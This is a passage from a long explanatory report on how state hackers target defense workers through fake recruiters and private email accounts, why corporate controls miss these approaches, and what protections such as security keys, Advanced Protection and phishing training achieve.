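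Once inside, the hackers sent more phishing messages to IT staff, whose accounts had greater access. They sometimes read old emails in hijacked mailboxes first so they could imitate the company's real password-reset messages. They also installed backdoors that stayed inactive for months, and used them to return after the company thought it had removed the hackers.

Mandiant has better evidence of what UNC1549 wanted than ESET had of the hackers' aims in the drone cases. The group installed a program that took regular screenshots on the computers of people who handled sensitive data or had special access to company systems. Such a program can record a drawing that an engineer views but never saves. El-Banna and colleagues do not identify any secrets that the hackers obtained this way. They also could not tell which passwords another program had taken from web browsers, because the hackers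 had deleted its output.

Mandiant describes the activity as suspected Iranian espionage. Check Point, which tracks the same group as Nimbus Manticore, links it to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Check Point Research's *Nimbus Manticore Deploys New Malware Targeting Europe* (2025) found that the group was paying more attention to Denmark, Sweden and Portugal, where it impersonated aerospace, defense and telecommunications organizations.

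The group remained active during the US military campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Check Point Research's *Fast and Furious* (2026) begins with messages sent in the weeks before the war that directed employees in Saudi Arabia and Australia to an archive disguised as a job opportunity at the consulting company Accenture. The archive contained a genuine Microsoft program and a settings file that made it load malware. The target then saw a false error message about being unable to connect to a "survey server", and might have concluded that the program had failed.

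During the war, the hackers posed as a US airline, and Check Point saw them expand into the US aviation sector. Check Point describes fake job offers as the group's usual method, but the hackers also used a Zoom installer containing malware and, in April, a fake download page for a database tool.

According to The Hacker News, Google reported in February 2026 that UNC6446, another group linked to Iran, had spread malware through résumé-building and personality-test programs. Such programs give job seekers an ordinary reason to install software. The group targeted people in aerospace and defense in the United States and the Middle East.

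### False recruitment sites for phones

A campaign reported in November 2026 suggests the method has spread further. *Pakistani hackers are spying on defense workers with fake job sites* (Starks, 2026) reports that the mobile security company Lookout found fake recruitment websites aimed mainly at Indian defense contractors and military personnel. Lookout had seen activity going back 12 months, and the campaign was still active.

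Visitors to the sites were persuaded to install an app that contained GravityRAT, spyware that can copy contacts, call logs, text messages and WhatsApp messages. One site listed Airbus, BAE Systems, Lockheed Martin and other defense companies as clients and displayed their logos. A site's Google Play button opened a message saying that the app was still under review there and that visitors should download it directly, which bypassed the checks Google runs on apps in its store.

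GravityRAT is commonly associated with a Pakistan-aligned group, but Starks described the hackers only as "possibly aligned" with the Pakistani government. Lookout noted that at least one site did not mention India, so the hackers could use the same approach on defense workers elsewhere. They may have learned to use false job offers from North Korea or Iran, or thought of this simple tactic themselves.

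### A work laptop or a home laptop

What hackers gain from a fake job offer depends heavily on where the target opens the file. In 2019, ESET found that the file gave hackers access to the company's network, and they could soon look up its administrator accounts. At least one employee had therefore almost certainly opened it on a computer connected to that network. People read LinkedIn messages at work, even ones about other jobs, and a salary list does not look dangerous.

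On a home computer, the same file would give the hackers the person's private documents, saved passwords and perhaps their email. The hackers would get little directly from the employer unless the person kept work files there or used the computer to log in to company systems. But the employer's endpoint monitoring, software that checks company devices for signs of an attack, would not detect them, so they might stay on the computer for a long time and wait for a work login.

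The line between the two is less clear for people who run computer systems. SentinelOne's *Don’t Call Us, We’ll Call Your APIs*, published in September 2026, describes a North Korean foothold on the Mac of an engineer at an IT services company. Such engineers often keep the logins for many of their company's servers on their own machines, so hacking one laptop can give access to those servers. The hackers belonged to TraderTraitor, a part of Lazarus that mostly steals cryptocurrency, but this victim had no connection to cryptocurrency.

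TraderTraitor also hid malware in programming exercises for job interviews. Some exercises used Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers. Terraform automatically downloads the add-ons a project needs, and these exercises made it download them from a server the hackers controlled. A candidate could read the code, find nothing obviously wrong and still install malware by running it. People usually take such tests on the computer that already has their programming tools, which may well be their work computer.

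A phone is harder to place in either group. It may belong to the employee and never connect to the corporate network, but it can still hold messages to colleagues, and the employee may carry it to work every day. The kind of data GravityRAT collects is therefore useful to attackers even if they have no way into the company.

People probably open these files at work less often than the published cases suggest. ESET investigated alongside the companies that hackers had attacked, and Mandiant investigates intrusions at organizations. Engineers who infect a home computer may never notice, and few would hire a company like Mandiant if they did.

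### What is known about AI recruiters

Google has reported that state hackers use AI both before and during an approach. Its February 2026 findings said that UNC2970, its name for the hackers behind Operation Dream Job, used AI tools to research targets. A North Korean group used Gemini to gather salary information, which would help a fake recruiter make a tempting but believable offer.

In November, Google said that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyze stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks, according to *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The intrusion in that headline is evidence that hackers use AI against aerospace targets, but not that they got in through a fake job offer. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a broader move from simple prompts to systems in which several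 AI agents work together.

Google can sometimes see hackers using its models, which is fairly direct evidence of AI use, but other researchers often have to infer it from the results. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) found that North Korean groups were adopting AI to different degrees. The table lists two of Microsoft's observations, as summarized in IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), alongside Check Point's evidence about the Iranian malware used during the war.

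| What researchers saw | What they inferred |
|---|---|
| One North Korean group recruiting for three false companies in quick succession in June 2026 | The group used AI to learn about targets and reach more of them |
| More than 100 tailored PDF lures, dozens of them created within minutes | An AI platform "highly likely" made them |
| Wordy function names and excessive error checks in Iranian malware | The programmers had help from AI |

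These conclusions are plausible, but each observation could have another explanation. A simple script can fill in a template and produce dozens of PDFs in minutes, and some programmers write wordy code without AI. The details tailored to each target make AI a more likely explanation for the PDFs. The group with the three false companies was TraderTraitor, which Microsoft calls Jade Sleet. It approached people in cybersecurity, AI, blockchain and recruitment, so its activity is only indirect evidence about the targeting of defense workers.

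Microsoft concluded that people still direct the North Korean operations and that AI mainly speeds up their work. AI may also make the fake recruiters more convincing. In 2019, their broken English was one of the few warning signs a target could see without technical knowledge, and a language model can now correct it.

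## Why corporate defenses miss these approaches

Companies can monitor their own mail systems, computers and accounts, but most of these approaches happened on systems they did not run and could not monitor. The Russian hackers of 2015 and 2016 wrote mostly to Gmail addresses, Dickson Yeo found recruits on LinkedIn, and the fake recruiters of 2019 sent their files through LinkedIn or OneDrive.

Star Blizzard, a group that almost certainly works for Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), has sent most of its spearphishing messages to personal email addresses. It may do this to get around the controls on corporate networks, according to *Russian FSB Cyber Actor Star Blizzard Continues Worldwide Spearphishing Campaigns*, issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and seven partner agencies. The group has targeted the defense sector, among others, since 2019, and in 2022 it seemed to expand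 to the defense industry and US Department of Energy facilities. Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said in an NSA statement that personal accounts can still lead to sensitive information but often have "a lower security bar".

In February 2026, Google's analysts also described attackers who focus on single devices and individuals, or who work in ways that avoid endpoint monitoring altogether (as reported by The Hacker News, 2026).

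### What each control can observe

The table compares six common security controls. Its answers are based on how each control works and on published investigations of the attacks, so a particular company's setup might do better or worse.

| Control | What it observes | Gmail phishing | LinkedIn recruitment | Job-offer malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | Messages to and from company addresses | No, except the few sent to work addresses | No | Only if the file or link came to a work address |
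| Web filter | Sites visited from company devices or the office network | Only if the target clicked at work | Visits to LinkedIn, but usually not the messages | The download, if it happened at work |
| Endpoint monitoring | Programs and files on company devices | Unlikely, because a false page installs nothing | No | Yes on a work computer, no on a home one |
| Login records | Logins to company accounts | Only if the hackers tried the password on a company account | No | Later, if the hackers moved through the network |
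| Data-loss detection | Sensitive files leaving company systems | Only work files that the target had forwarded to Gmail | Copied files, but not what a person writes from memory | Possibly, when the hackers sent data out |
| Insider-threat program | Unusual behavior by staff, and reports about them | Only if the target reported it | Sometimes, through reports, travel or odd downloads | Only if the target reported it |

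Mail filters check the sender, links and attachments of each message before delivering it. Google also filters Gmail, but does not tell an engineer's employer what it finds. Job-offer files can be hard to catch even when they arrive at a work address. In 2019, the hackers used a password-protected archive, which a filter cannot scan without the password.

Web filters record or block the sites that people visit from company devices or the office network. A filter could have blocked the fake Google page if an engineer had clicked the link at work and the filter already listed the address as malicious. Encryption hides LinkedIn messages unless the company decrypts its employees' web traffic, as some do. Even a company that can read the messages might not spot a fake recruiter, whose first message can look just like a real one's.

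Endpoint monitoring has the best chance of catching malware because it records which programs run on a company device and what they do. The 2019 hackers made detection harder by relying mostly on tools that come with Windows, so the monitoring software would have had to detect unusual behavior by an ordinary program.

A company's login records show who logged in to its accounts, when and from where, but Google holds the equivalent records for Gmail. The company's records become useful once an intruder tries a stolen password on a work account, perhaps from another country. But The Hacker News reports that Chinese groups scouting defense companies route their traffic through home and commercial networks, which helps them blend in and get past location checks. A login through such a network could look like an employee working from home.

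Data-loss detection scans outgoing email, uploads and copies to portable drives for sensitive files. It might flag an engineer forwarding a slide deck to Gmail, but it cannot detect people sharing what they know. The Army officer who wrote about Afghanistan for Yeo could have done it at home from memory. Kevin Mallory scanned paper documents at a FedEx store more than four years after he left government service.

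An insider-threat program combines such records with reports from colleagues and managers to identify staff who may be misusing their access. It is the control most likely to detect a recruitment, because a recruit may travel, download unusual files or suddenly have more money. US government contractors must have one, but many of these programs do not account for recruiting channels or professional outreach, according to *Your Next Insider Threat May Start with a Job Application* (Ouellette, 2026). Colleagues may also have nothing to report, as at GE, where David Zheng's colleagues thought he was going to a family wedding.

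### Where an employer's authority ends

An employer has very little authority over an engineer's Gmail account. In the United States, opening it without permission would usually be a crime, and many states bar employers from demanding workers' social media passwords. A company can ban staff from forwarding work files to personal email and restrict what they do on company laptops, but it cannot check whether someone abroad has logged in to their personal accounts. It has even less influence over retired officers and laid-off engineers, whom foreign recruiters also approach.

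Even a very cautious company can protect its clients' files without protecting its employees' personal email. Keven Gambold, a drone consultant whom the Russian hackers targeted, told the Associated Press that his company handled clients' proprietary data on stand-alone computers and sent hard drives by FedEx.

DCSA has the same limit. In 2018, when it was still the Defense Security Service, its spokeswoman Cynthia McGovern told AP that it had "no insight into or oversight of anyone's personal email accounts", how people protected them, or how they learned that something was wrong. The agency concentrated on protecting corporate computer networks.

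DCSA still works mainly through the companies. It carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025, according to GAO, and documented over 800 security violations at contractor facilities. Those reviews were less than 40 percent of the inspections it is supposed to do, according to *GAO*, a summary by the homeland security news site HSToday. More inspections would help protect classified material at those facilities, but inspectors would still have no access to private mailboxes.

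US cybersecurity rules for contractors are also limited to company systems. The Pentagon's standard contract clause covers unclassified systems that handle sensitive defense information and are owned by the contractor or operated for it. An engineer's Gmail account is not normally covered, even if the engineer has improperly sent a controlled drawing to it.

The reporting rules for hacking incidents also focus on contractors' own systems. *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires cleared defense contractors to immediately report a cyber incident on a system approved for classified information. For other systems, contractors follow the terms of their contracts. After an incident, Pentagon staff can ask to examine a contractor's equipment, but only to find out whether defense information left the contractor's own network or system, and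 what it was.

The Pentagon's newer certification program, CMMC, checks whether companies meet these requirements. It applies to systems that process, store or transmit certain government information during a contract, according to the University of Central Florida's College of Sciences. The Pentagon was due to require outside certification for many contractors from November 10, 2026, but suspended that phase in July, according to Strike Graph, which sells compliance software. Even under full enforcement, a small drone company could pass every check while its chief engineer protected a personal Gmail account with an old, reused password.

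### Reporting depends on recognizing the approach

Cleared staff do have one duty that extends into their private lives, which is to report suspicious contacts. Contractors must report any attempt by anyone, "regardless of nationality", to elicit information from a cleared employee, and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting the employee. They must also make sure cleared employees know what to tell the facility security officer, who handles security at a cleared site. The eCFR text makes no exception for approaches outside work, so a LinkedIn message that an engineer reads at home can count as a suspicious contact.

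This works only if the person recognizes the approach. An engineer who spots a fake Google alert may assume it is ordinary crime and delete it. Yeo never told the Army officer who the client was, so the officer had no obvious reason to report him.

People who become suspicious late have another reason to stay quiet. Contractors must also report "adverse information" about cleared employees, which is anything that may count against their eligibility for access. An engineer who has already taken $1,000 from a stranger may fear losing their clearance if they ask for help.

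The duty is also mostly limited to contacts with cleared employees, so it may not cover an uncleared engineer at a drone company, even one who knows the unclassified parts of a design very well.

Cleared facilities nevertheless sent DCSA nearly 24,000 suspicious contact reports in fiscal 2021, according to HSToday, and over 26,000 in fiscal 2022, according to Lisenbee. In 2025, a DCSA official named Redding put the number at about 30,000 a year. Redding said the agency could distill these into 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity, according to Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*. That is roughly one report in seven. The rising total could mean that spies are approaching more people, that more people are reporting them, or both.

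The reports also give a skewed picture of how spies make contact. In DCSA's latest threat report (2026), the most common method was sending résumés to cleared companies, at 28 percent of reported attempts. Attempts to exploit experts, such as through paid consultations, made up another 21 percent. Email was the most common channel, at 32 percent. A senior DCSA official said "the inbox and the HR department" were now part of the front line, along with the firewall.

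A company receives résumés directly and can report them without any employee having to admit anything, but DCSA learns of a private LinkedIn conversation only if the employee decides to mention it. The figures therefore probably understate the share of approaches that spies make through private accounts.

### From a private account into the company

An intruder can sometimes use a private account to get into the corporate network. Richard Ford, chief scientist at the security company Forcepoint, told the Associated Press that for a good operator, "it's like hammering a wedge".

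The simplest way in is a reused password. If an engineer uses the same password for Gmail and work, a fake Google login page captures the password for both. Using different passwords does not always help, because Chrome offers to save passwords to the user's Google account. An attacker who controls that account may find the work password there.

An attacker can also steal a login session by copying its cookies, the small pieces of data a browser stores to keep a user logged in. CISA reports that Star Blizzard used EvilGinx, an openly available tool, to capture passwords and cookies when targets logged in through fake pages. Malware on a home computer can copy cookies too, including one for the company's webmail if the engineer has checked work email there.

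An attacker may not need to enter the company's network if the target has forwarded documents to a private account. AP noted that such accounts can contain snippets of classified information because people were careless or found it convenient. Star Blizzard stole emails and attachments from its victims' inboxes and sometimes set up a forwarding rule to receive their new mail. Such a rule can keep working after the victim changes the password.

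Hackers can also write to the victim's colleagues. Star Blizzard copied contact lists and mailing lists to find new targets, and sent phishing messages from accounts it had broken into. A colleague's company may filter such a message, but it would pass the usual checks for a forged sender because it comes from the victim's real address.

### Cisco in 2022 and Okta in 2023

Two breaches at technology companies show that attackers can get into a corporate network through a personal Google account. Neither company is mainly a defense contractor, so the breaches are not evidence that spies have used this route to steal weapons designs.

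An attacker took over a Cisco employee's personal Google account, which contained a work password because the employee had saved it in Chrome with password syncing turned on. According to Cisco Talos (2022), the company's security research group, the attacker still had to get past multi-factor authentication. The attacker sent repeated login prompts to the employee's phone, and over several days callers posing as trusted support organizations urged the employee to accept one, which the employee eventually did.

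The attacker then registered new devices for future logins and connected to Cisco's VPN, which lets staff reach the corporate network from outside. Cisco's security team got an alert only after the attacker had gained administrator rights and started logging in to multiple systems. The company learned of the possible breach on May 24, 2022. The attacker stole the contents of one cloud folder, which Cisco said were not sensitive, and employees' login data.

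Cisco Talos attributed the attack with moderate to high confidence to a broker who breaks into companies and sells the access to other criminals. The broker had ties to several criminal groups, one of them linked to Russia, but Cisco described that group as motivated by money. There is no sign that a state was involved.

State involvement is more plausible in the Okta case. An employee of Okta, which provides login services to other companies, had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a company laptop. The username and password of a service account (an account used by software) had been saved to that profile. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, concluded that the "most likely" explanation was that someone had broken into the employee's personal Google account or personal device. Entry through a personal account or device is therefore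 less certain than at Cisco.

From September 28 to October 17, 2023, an intruder had access to support files belonging to 134 Okta customers. Some files contained session tokens, which the intruder used to take over sessions at five customers. 1Password, an Okta customer, reported suspicious activity on September 29, but Okta's investigators missed the downloads for 14 days because they were checking the log entries created when someone opens a file from within a support case. The intruder had used a separate files page, which creates a different kind of entry. The investigators found the account the intruder had used after another customer, BeyondTrust, gave them a suspicious internet address on October 13.

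Bradbury does not name the attacker. But Cloudflare, an internet services company and one of the five customers, had a second break-in that November. Someone used one access token and three service accounts stolen in the Okta breach. Cloudflare had failed to replace these credentials because it wrongly thought they were unused. In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas write that Cloudflare believes a state was responsible for this second attack, but they do not name the state. They write as if the same attacker carried out both breaches. That may be right, but stolen logins can change hands, so a state's role in the Okta breach remains unproven.

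The intruder at Cloudflare looked for information on how the company managed its network and who could get into it. They copied 76 collections of source code to a server inside the company. Cloudflare could not confirm that the code had left its systems but treated it as stolen. An automatic alert went off on November 23, two minutes after the intruder added an account to an administrator group and nine days after the first probing.

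Cisco's and Cloudflare's own alerts came when the intruder was already inside, and at Okta, customers noticed the problem first. None of the three reports mentions an alert when someone broke into a personal account.

### The odds across a team

Hackers who want a way into a company can usually try many of its employees. Suppose they send a false login page to the private accounts of 20 engineers, and each engineer has a 10 percent chance of giving up a password. The 10 percent is an assumption, not a measured rate. Each engineer then has a 90 percent chance of keeping the password safe, and the chance that all 20 do is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12 percent. The chance that at least one gives up a password is therefore:

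1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88, or 88 percent

If training halved each engineer's risk to 5 percent, the chance of at least one stolen password would still be about 64 percent.

The calculation assumes that one engineer's mistake does not make another's more or less likely. That is probably not quite true, because a convincing message may fool several people. Suppose the hackers have a 50 percent chance of writing a message with a 20 percent chance of fooling each engineer, and otherwise write one that fools nobody. Each engineer's overall risk is still 10 percent, but the chance of at least one stolen password falls to about 49 percent. It would fall further if the engineers warned each other, but rise if the hackers kept trying with better messages.

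Hackers who steal a Gmail password still need a saved work password, a stolen session or some other way into the corporate network, so the chance of a break-in at the company is lower than 88 percent.

### Thefts through company networks

The best-documented large thefts of defense data came through company networks, which is good reason to doubt that private accounts matter as much. SecurityWeek's *Hacktivists, State Actors, Cybercriminals Target Global Defense Industry, Google Warns* reports that Google's analysts found Chinese hacking made up the largest share of espionage against the defense industry. These hackers often get in through edge devices, such as firewalls and VPN equipment that connect a company to the internet, or through software flaws that the maker does not yet know about, and then stay for a long time. They can do this without an engineer's Gmail password, and a company's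 network holds far more designs than almost any private mailbox.

Part of the difference may come from companies keeping more records than individuals do. Companies store logs, hire investigators and have to report some incidents to the government. An engineer has few logs for a personal email account and may never find out that someone copied the messages. Much of what is known about private approaches comes from spies' mistakes, such as the Russian hackers' public Bitly account and Xu's phone backups.

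Some network thefts may also have started in private accounts without anyone knowing. If Cisco had not traced the stolen password to the employee's Google account, the break-in would have looked like an attacker using a valid work login.

Thefts of email from private accounts could be common and mostly undetected, or they could be rare. AP described no confirmed theft of email from any of the 87 defense workers in its reporting. A contractor that finds no trace of such thefts on its own systems has learned very little about which is true, because most of the traces would be on systems it cannot inspect.

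## What protects people outside the company network

A security key or passkey is an engineer's best protection against a fake login page, and it works without an employer's help. It is useless against a recruiter who pays for reports, because the recruiter never needs a password. Stopping recruiters depends on people recognizing and reporting them, and there is much less evidence about what helps people do that.

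### How a security key defeats a false page

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly to a phone. A passkey does the same job using the phone or computer itself, which the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. Both work in roughly this way:

1. When an engineer adds a key to her Google account, the key generates a pair of linked numbers for Google's web address. It keeps the private number secret, and Google stores the public one.
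2. When she later logs in, Google sends her browser a new random number.
3. The browser adds the address of the page she is on, and the key uses its private number to sign both.
4. Google uses the public number to check the signature, and also checks that the address is its own.

The key protects the engineer even if she lands on a relay page at a misspelled address and doesn't notice the misspelling. The relay can get a random number from Google and pass it to her browser, but the key has no login for the misspelled address, so it signs nothing. If it did sign, the signature would cover the wrong address and Google would reject it.

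*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) points out that a one-time code has no such safeguard, because the app that generates it cannot detect which site the user is visiting.

A security key protects an account fully only if the account accepts no weaker way to sign in. Google's *Protect users with the Advanced Protection Program* warns organizations that allowing security codes alongside keys or passkeys weakens security. An attacker could use a fake sign-in page to tell the user that the key isn't working and ask for a code instead.

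### What Google measured in 2018

Doerfler and colleagues, who worked at Google and New York University, studied login challenges, the requests for extra proof of identity that Google makes when a login looks suspicious. They analyzed logins from February to May 2018 that they had traced to hijackers. Their data covered 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers, and 453 to attackers who had targeted 214 specific accounts.

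For each type of challenge, they calculated the share that hijackers failed to pass:

| Challenge | Ordinary phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the last login location | 10% | Too few cases |
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% (±6 points) |
| Code from an app | 94% (±7 points) | Too few cases |
| Prompt on a phone | 99% | 90% (±9 points) |
| Security key | 100% (±28 points) | Both of two attacks |

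Phone prompts probably did better than text codes because they show the device and location of whoever is trying to log in. A person at home in Ohio may notice that the login is coming from another country. Some attackers may also have tricked phone companies into giving them control of a victim's number, which would let them receive the codes.

The evidence for security keys is weaker than it appears. Google's *New research* (2019) reported that no user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation, but the paper's sample included only two targeted attacks on accounts with keys. The way keys work is a better reason to trust them.

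The 76 percent for text codes is also a share of challenges rather than people, and attackers could try again. Some attackers who got in faced as many as nine challenges. If every attempt had an independent 24 percent chance of success, an attacker who made three attempts would get in 56 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker with no way to obtain the codes will keep failing. But persistence probably helps.

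Google was investigating criminals who charged about $750 to break into an account and sometimes kept trying for a month. A military intelligence service can spend far more on targeting one engineer, so the 2018 figures may be too optimistic for defense workers.

The figures are also old. In the 2022 break-in at Cisco, the attacker wore someone down with repeated login prompts and phone calls until they accepted a prompt. By 2026, Russian hackers were also abusing app permissions and application-specific passwords to bypass the normal login.

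People lose security keys or leave them at home. Doerfler and colleagues found that among Google users who had turned on two-factor authentication, 67 percent of logins with a security key succeeded, compared with 82 percent of those with a text code. Almost everyone who used the key succeeded, so most failures came from people who gave up or chose another method. Keeping a spare key somewhere safe would solve much of this problem.

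### Google's Advanced Protection Program

Google's Advanced Protection Program offers stricter security to people at high risk. Members must log in with a security key or passkey. Google also limits which outside apps can read their data, checks downloads more carefully, and takes extra steps to verify anyone who tries to recover the account. On members' Android phones, the program allows only apps from verified stores.

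Several of these rules address methods used in the documented cases. The limits on outside apps make it harder for hackers to trick a target into granting an app access to Gmail. The Android rule should block the GravityRAT spyware, which hackers persuaded people to download directly from fake recruitment sites. Stricter account recovery matters because an attacker who cannot get past a key may pose as an owner who has lost it.

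Google's Advanced Protection Program is free, although members who want a physical key may have to buy one. Since July 2024, people have been able to join with a passkey instead, according to Google's *Passkeys are now available for high risk users*, so someone with a recent phone may not need to buy anything. Google's *Common questions with Advanced Protection Program* advises people at high risk to enroll both their work and personal accounts.

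The program's drawbacks are that some apps that need access to email or Google Drive stop working, and members who get locked out wait longer to recover their accounts. In its help pages, Google explains what the program blocks but gives no figures for how many break-ins it has prevented. The program covers only Google accounts, so an engineer's LinkedIn profile needs its own protection.

### Theft after a secure login

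A security key protects the login, but malware can steal the session that follows. Members of Google's Advanced Protection need their key the first time they log in on a device, and Google may not ask for it again while they stay signed in. If an engineer opens a fake recruiter's file on her home computer, malware in the file can copy the cookies that keep her logged in, and the attacker can use them to get into her account without her password or key.

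*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains that no software on its own can reliably prevent cookie theft, because malware that controls a computer can read the same files and memory as the browser. Google instead makes stolen cookies expire quickly. Chrome creates a private key inside the computer's security chip, which does not let the key be copied out. The website issues short-lived cookies and renews them only if Chrome proves that it still has the key, which an attacker on another computer can't do.

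Google released Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in Chrome for Windows in April 2026 and planned to add Macs. In May, it turned DBSC on by default for Workspace, its service for organizations, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). The May notice does not cover the private Gmail accounts that spies often target, although the April release was not limited to Workspace.

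Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft but give no number. The system works only on websites that add support for it, and malware still running on the engineer's computer can read her mail there. It also would not stop a relay page that captures a text code, because the attacker's computer completes that login and the session would be tied to that computer. Someone worried about both false login pages and malware therefore needs a security key as well as protected sessions.

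### Warnings from providers and governments

Email providers can warn people the government never contacts. Google has shown Gmail users alerts about suspected government-backed attacks since 2012, and Microsoft sends similar ones. A provider may send an alert because it detected a phishing message or malicious attachment, even one it blocked.

Such an alert means the provider believes that state hackers tried to get into the account, not that they succeeded. Google delays its alerts and sends them in batches to keep hackers from working out how it detected them, so a target may hear of an attempt long after it happened. The absence of an alert proves little, because a provider can miss an attack and knows nothing about approaches on other services.

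The Russian hackers of 2015 and 2016 disguised their phishing messages as Google security alerts, so people have good reason to distrust real ones. The safe response is to ignore any link in an alert, type the provider's address into the browser and check the account's security page.

AP found that US officials had warned almost none of the defense workers it interviewed about that campaign. Since 2018, governments have published more general warnings, including the NCSC notice of April 2025 and the Five Eyes bulletin of June 2026. The NCSC asks people who think they are targets to contact the nearest FBI office, submit a tip online or call.

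General warnings can reach people whom investigators have not identified, but each person must still realize that they are a target. A personal warning is more useful because it can name the account and the date, which lets the person check what happened. The general warnings do not show whether the FBI now contacts individual targets more often than it did in 2016.

### Does anti-phishing training work?

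Many employers send their staff simulated phishing messages and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The best recent evidence suggests this helps very little.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on an eight-month experiment with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. The experiment randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked a link in a simulated phishing message. Trained staff fell for these messages at an average rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

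The content of the message mattered far more. In the control group, fewer than 2 percent clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. Staff completed only 24 percent of the lessons, and more than half of the lessons ended within 10 seconds. People who completed interactive lessons did better later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

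Ho and colleagues also found that employees who had recently completed the mandatory annual security course were no less likely to click than those who had completed it long before. This comparison was not randomized, and it cannot show how people would have behaved if they had never taken the course.

Other studies are no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) compared employees who were offered voluntary training after clicking on a phishing message with employees who were not. In the group offered training, 801 people clicked on two or more messages, compared with 647 in the other group.

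In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analyzed 17 phishing tests on 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked in one test clicked in the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for everyone else. Most of this gap arose because some people were always more likely to click, but clicking and seeing the lesson seemed to add between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Hydari and colleagues think clicking without bad consequences may have made people bolder. Lesson pages that clearly explained how to report a message could largely remove the effect.

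Hydari and colleagues could not separate the effects of the lesson and the click, because everyone who clicked saw a lesson. The small benefit in the San Diego experiment is more convincing because those effects could be separated there. In the earlier example of 20 engineers, a 1.7-point benefit would reduce each engineer's chance of giving up a password from 10 to 8.3 percent, and the chance of at least one theft from 88 to about 82 percent.

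All three studies tested work email. An engineer reading Gmail at home may be more relaxed or more suspicious, and the studies do not show which. They also did not test whether training helps people recognize a fake recruiter, who may not send a link.

### Protection against false recruiters

Britain's main effort against false recruiters is *Think Before You Link*, a campaign by the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises organizations on security. The campaign gives employers posters, case studies and briefings. An app launched in May 2022 helps people recognize fake profiles, report them and remove them from their contacts, according to the University of Portsmouth (2022).

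The published results mostly show how many people the campaign reached. The Government Security Profession's *Think Before You Link to the civil service and beyond* (2021) reports that a short run of LinkedIn advertisements got more than 85,000 views, but views do not show whether anyone later turned down a false recruiter. In its campaign pack, NPSA tells employers to take measurements before the campaign and survey staff afterwards, but there seem to be no published results from these surveys.

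In a survey of 2,000 British professionals, about a quarter either did not check requests to connect or accepted them despite warning signs, which shows that there is a problem to solve. The University of Portsmouth's *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause*, which describes the survey, calls fake profiles a leading cause of security breaches. The survey cannot establish that, because people can accept a stranger's request without revealing a secret.

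LinkedIn removes fake accounts and lets members verify their identity or workplace. It stopped 11.6 million fake accounts at registration in the first half of 2021, according to CIR Magazine's *New tool to protect businesses and public from spy threats*. Most were probably spam or fraud, and the figure does not measure how many got through or how many belonged to spies.

Profile verification should help most against impostors. A hacker posing as a Collins Aerospace recruiter would struggle to prove that he worked there. But many real recruiters are also unverified, so a missing badge is only weak evidence that a recruiter is fake. Verification would not have exposed Dickson Yeo, who used his real identity.

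Employers can help by giving staff somewhere to ask about an offer before they accept it. The NCSC advises government employees to have a security officer review any outside work. It also tells employers to explain exactly which information is sensitive, and to offer financial, career and mental health support to staff, including those who are leaving. Offering this support is sensible because Yeo's handlers told him to look for people with money problems or grievances at work. The NCSC notice gives no evidence that these measures reduce recruitment.

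A reporting channel works best before any money changes hands, when people have less to fear from using it. Many of these approaches begin with a job offer, so employers could make early reporting easier by promising not to punish people for considering another job. Checks on recruiters and applicants can go too far. Kyzer (2026) argues in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring* that agencies need to recognize the risk without making it harder to hire the people they need.

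### Should employers or governments protect private accounts?

Congress authorized some protection in 2016. Nextgov's *Lawmakers Want Off-the-Clock ‘Cyber Protection’ for Some Pentagon Personnel* (2016) reported that senators wanted to let the Pentagon protect high-risk staff outside work. The proposal became section 1645 of the defense authorization act for 2017, which took effect in December 2016 and appears as a note in the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program*.

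Under section 1645, the secretary of defense "may provide" support for the personal devices of Pentagon personnel whose jobs make them highly vulnerable to hacking or hostile information collection. The devices must also be highly vulnerable. The support can include training, advice and assistance, if the department has the resources. The law does not encourage staff to use their own devices for official work.

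The law has two large gaps. It covers the Pentagon's own personnel but does not mention contractors' employees, who made up most of the 87 defense workers on AP's list. It also covers devices and the networks they connect to, but does not mention online accounts. Advice about a phone could easily extend to the Gmail account on it, but the Pentagon has no duty to offer advice on either.

Intelligence staff have stronger rights. *Cyber protection support for the personnel of the intelligence community*, a section of the U.S. Code enacted in 2019, explicitly covers personal accounts, including email, cloud storage and social media. In 2022, Congress changed the wording from "may provide" to "shall offer" and required agencies to help eligible staff who ask. Congress could extend the same offer to Pentagon staff and to cleared employees of contractors.

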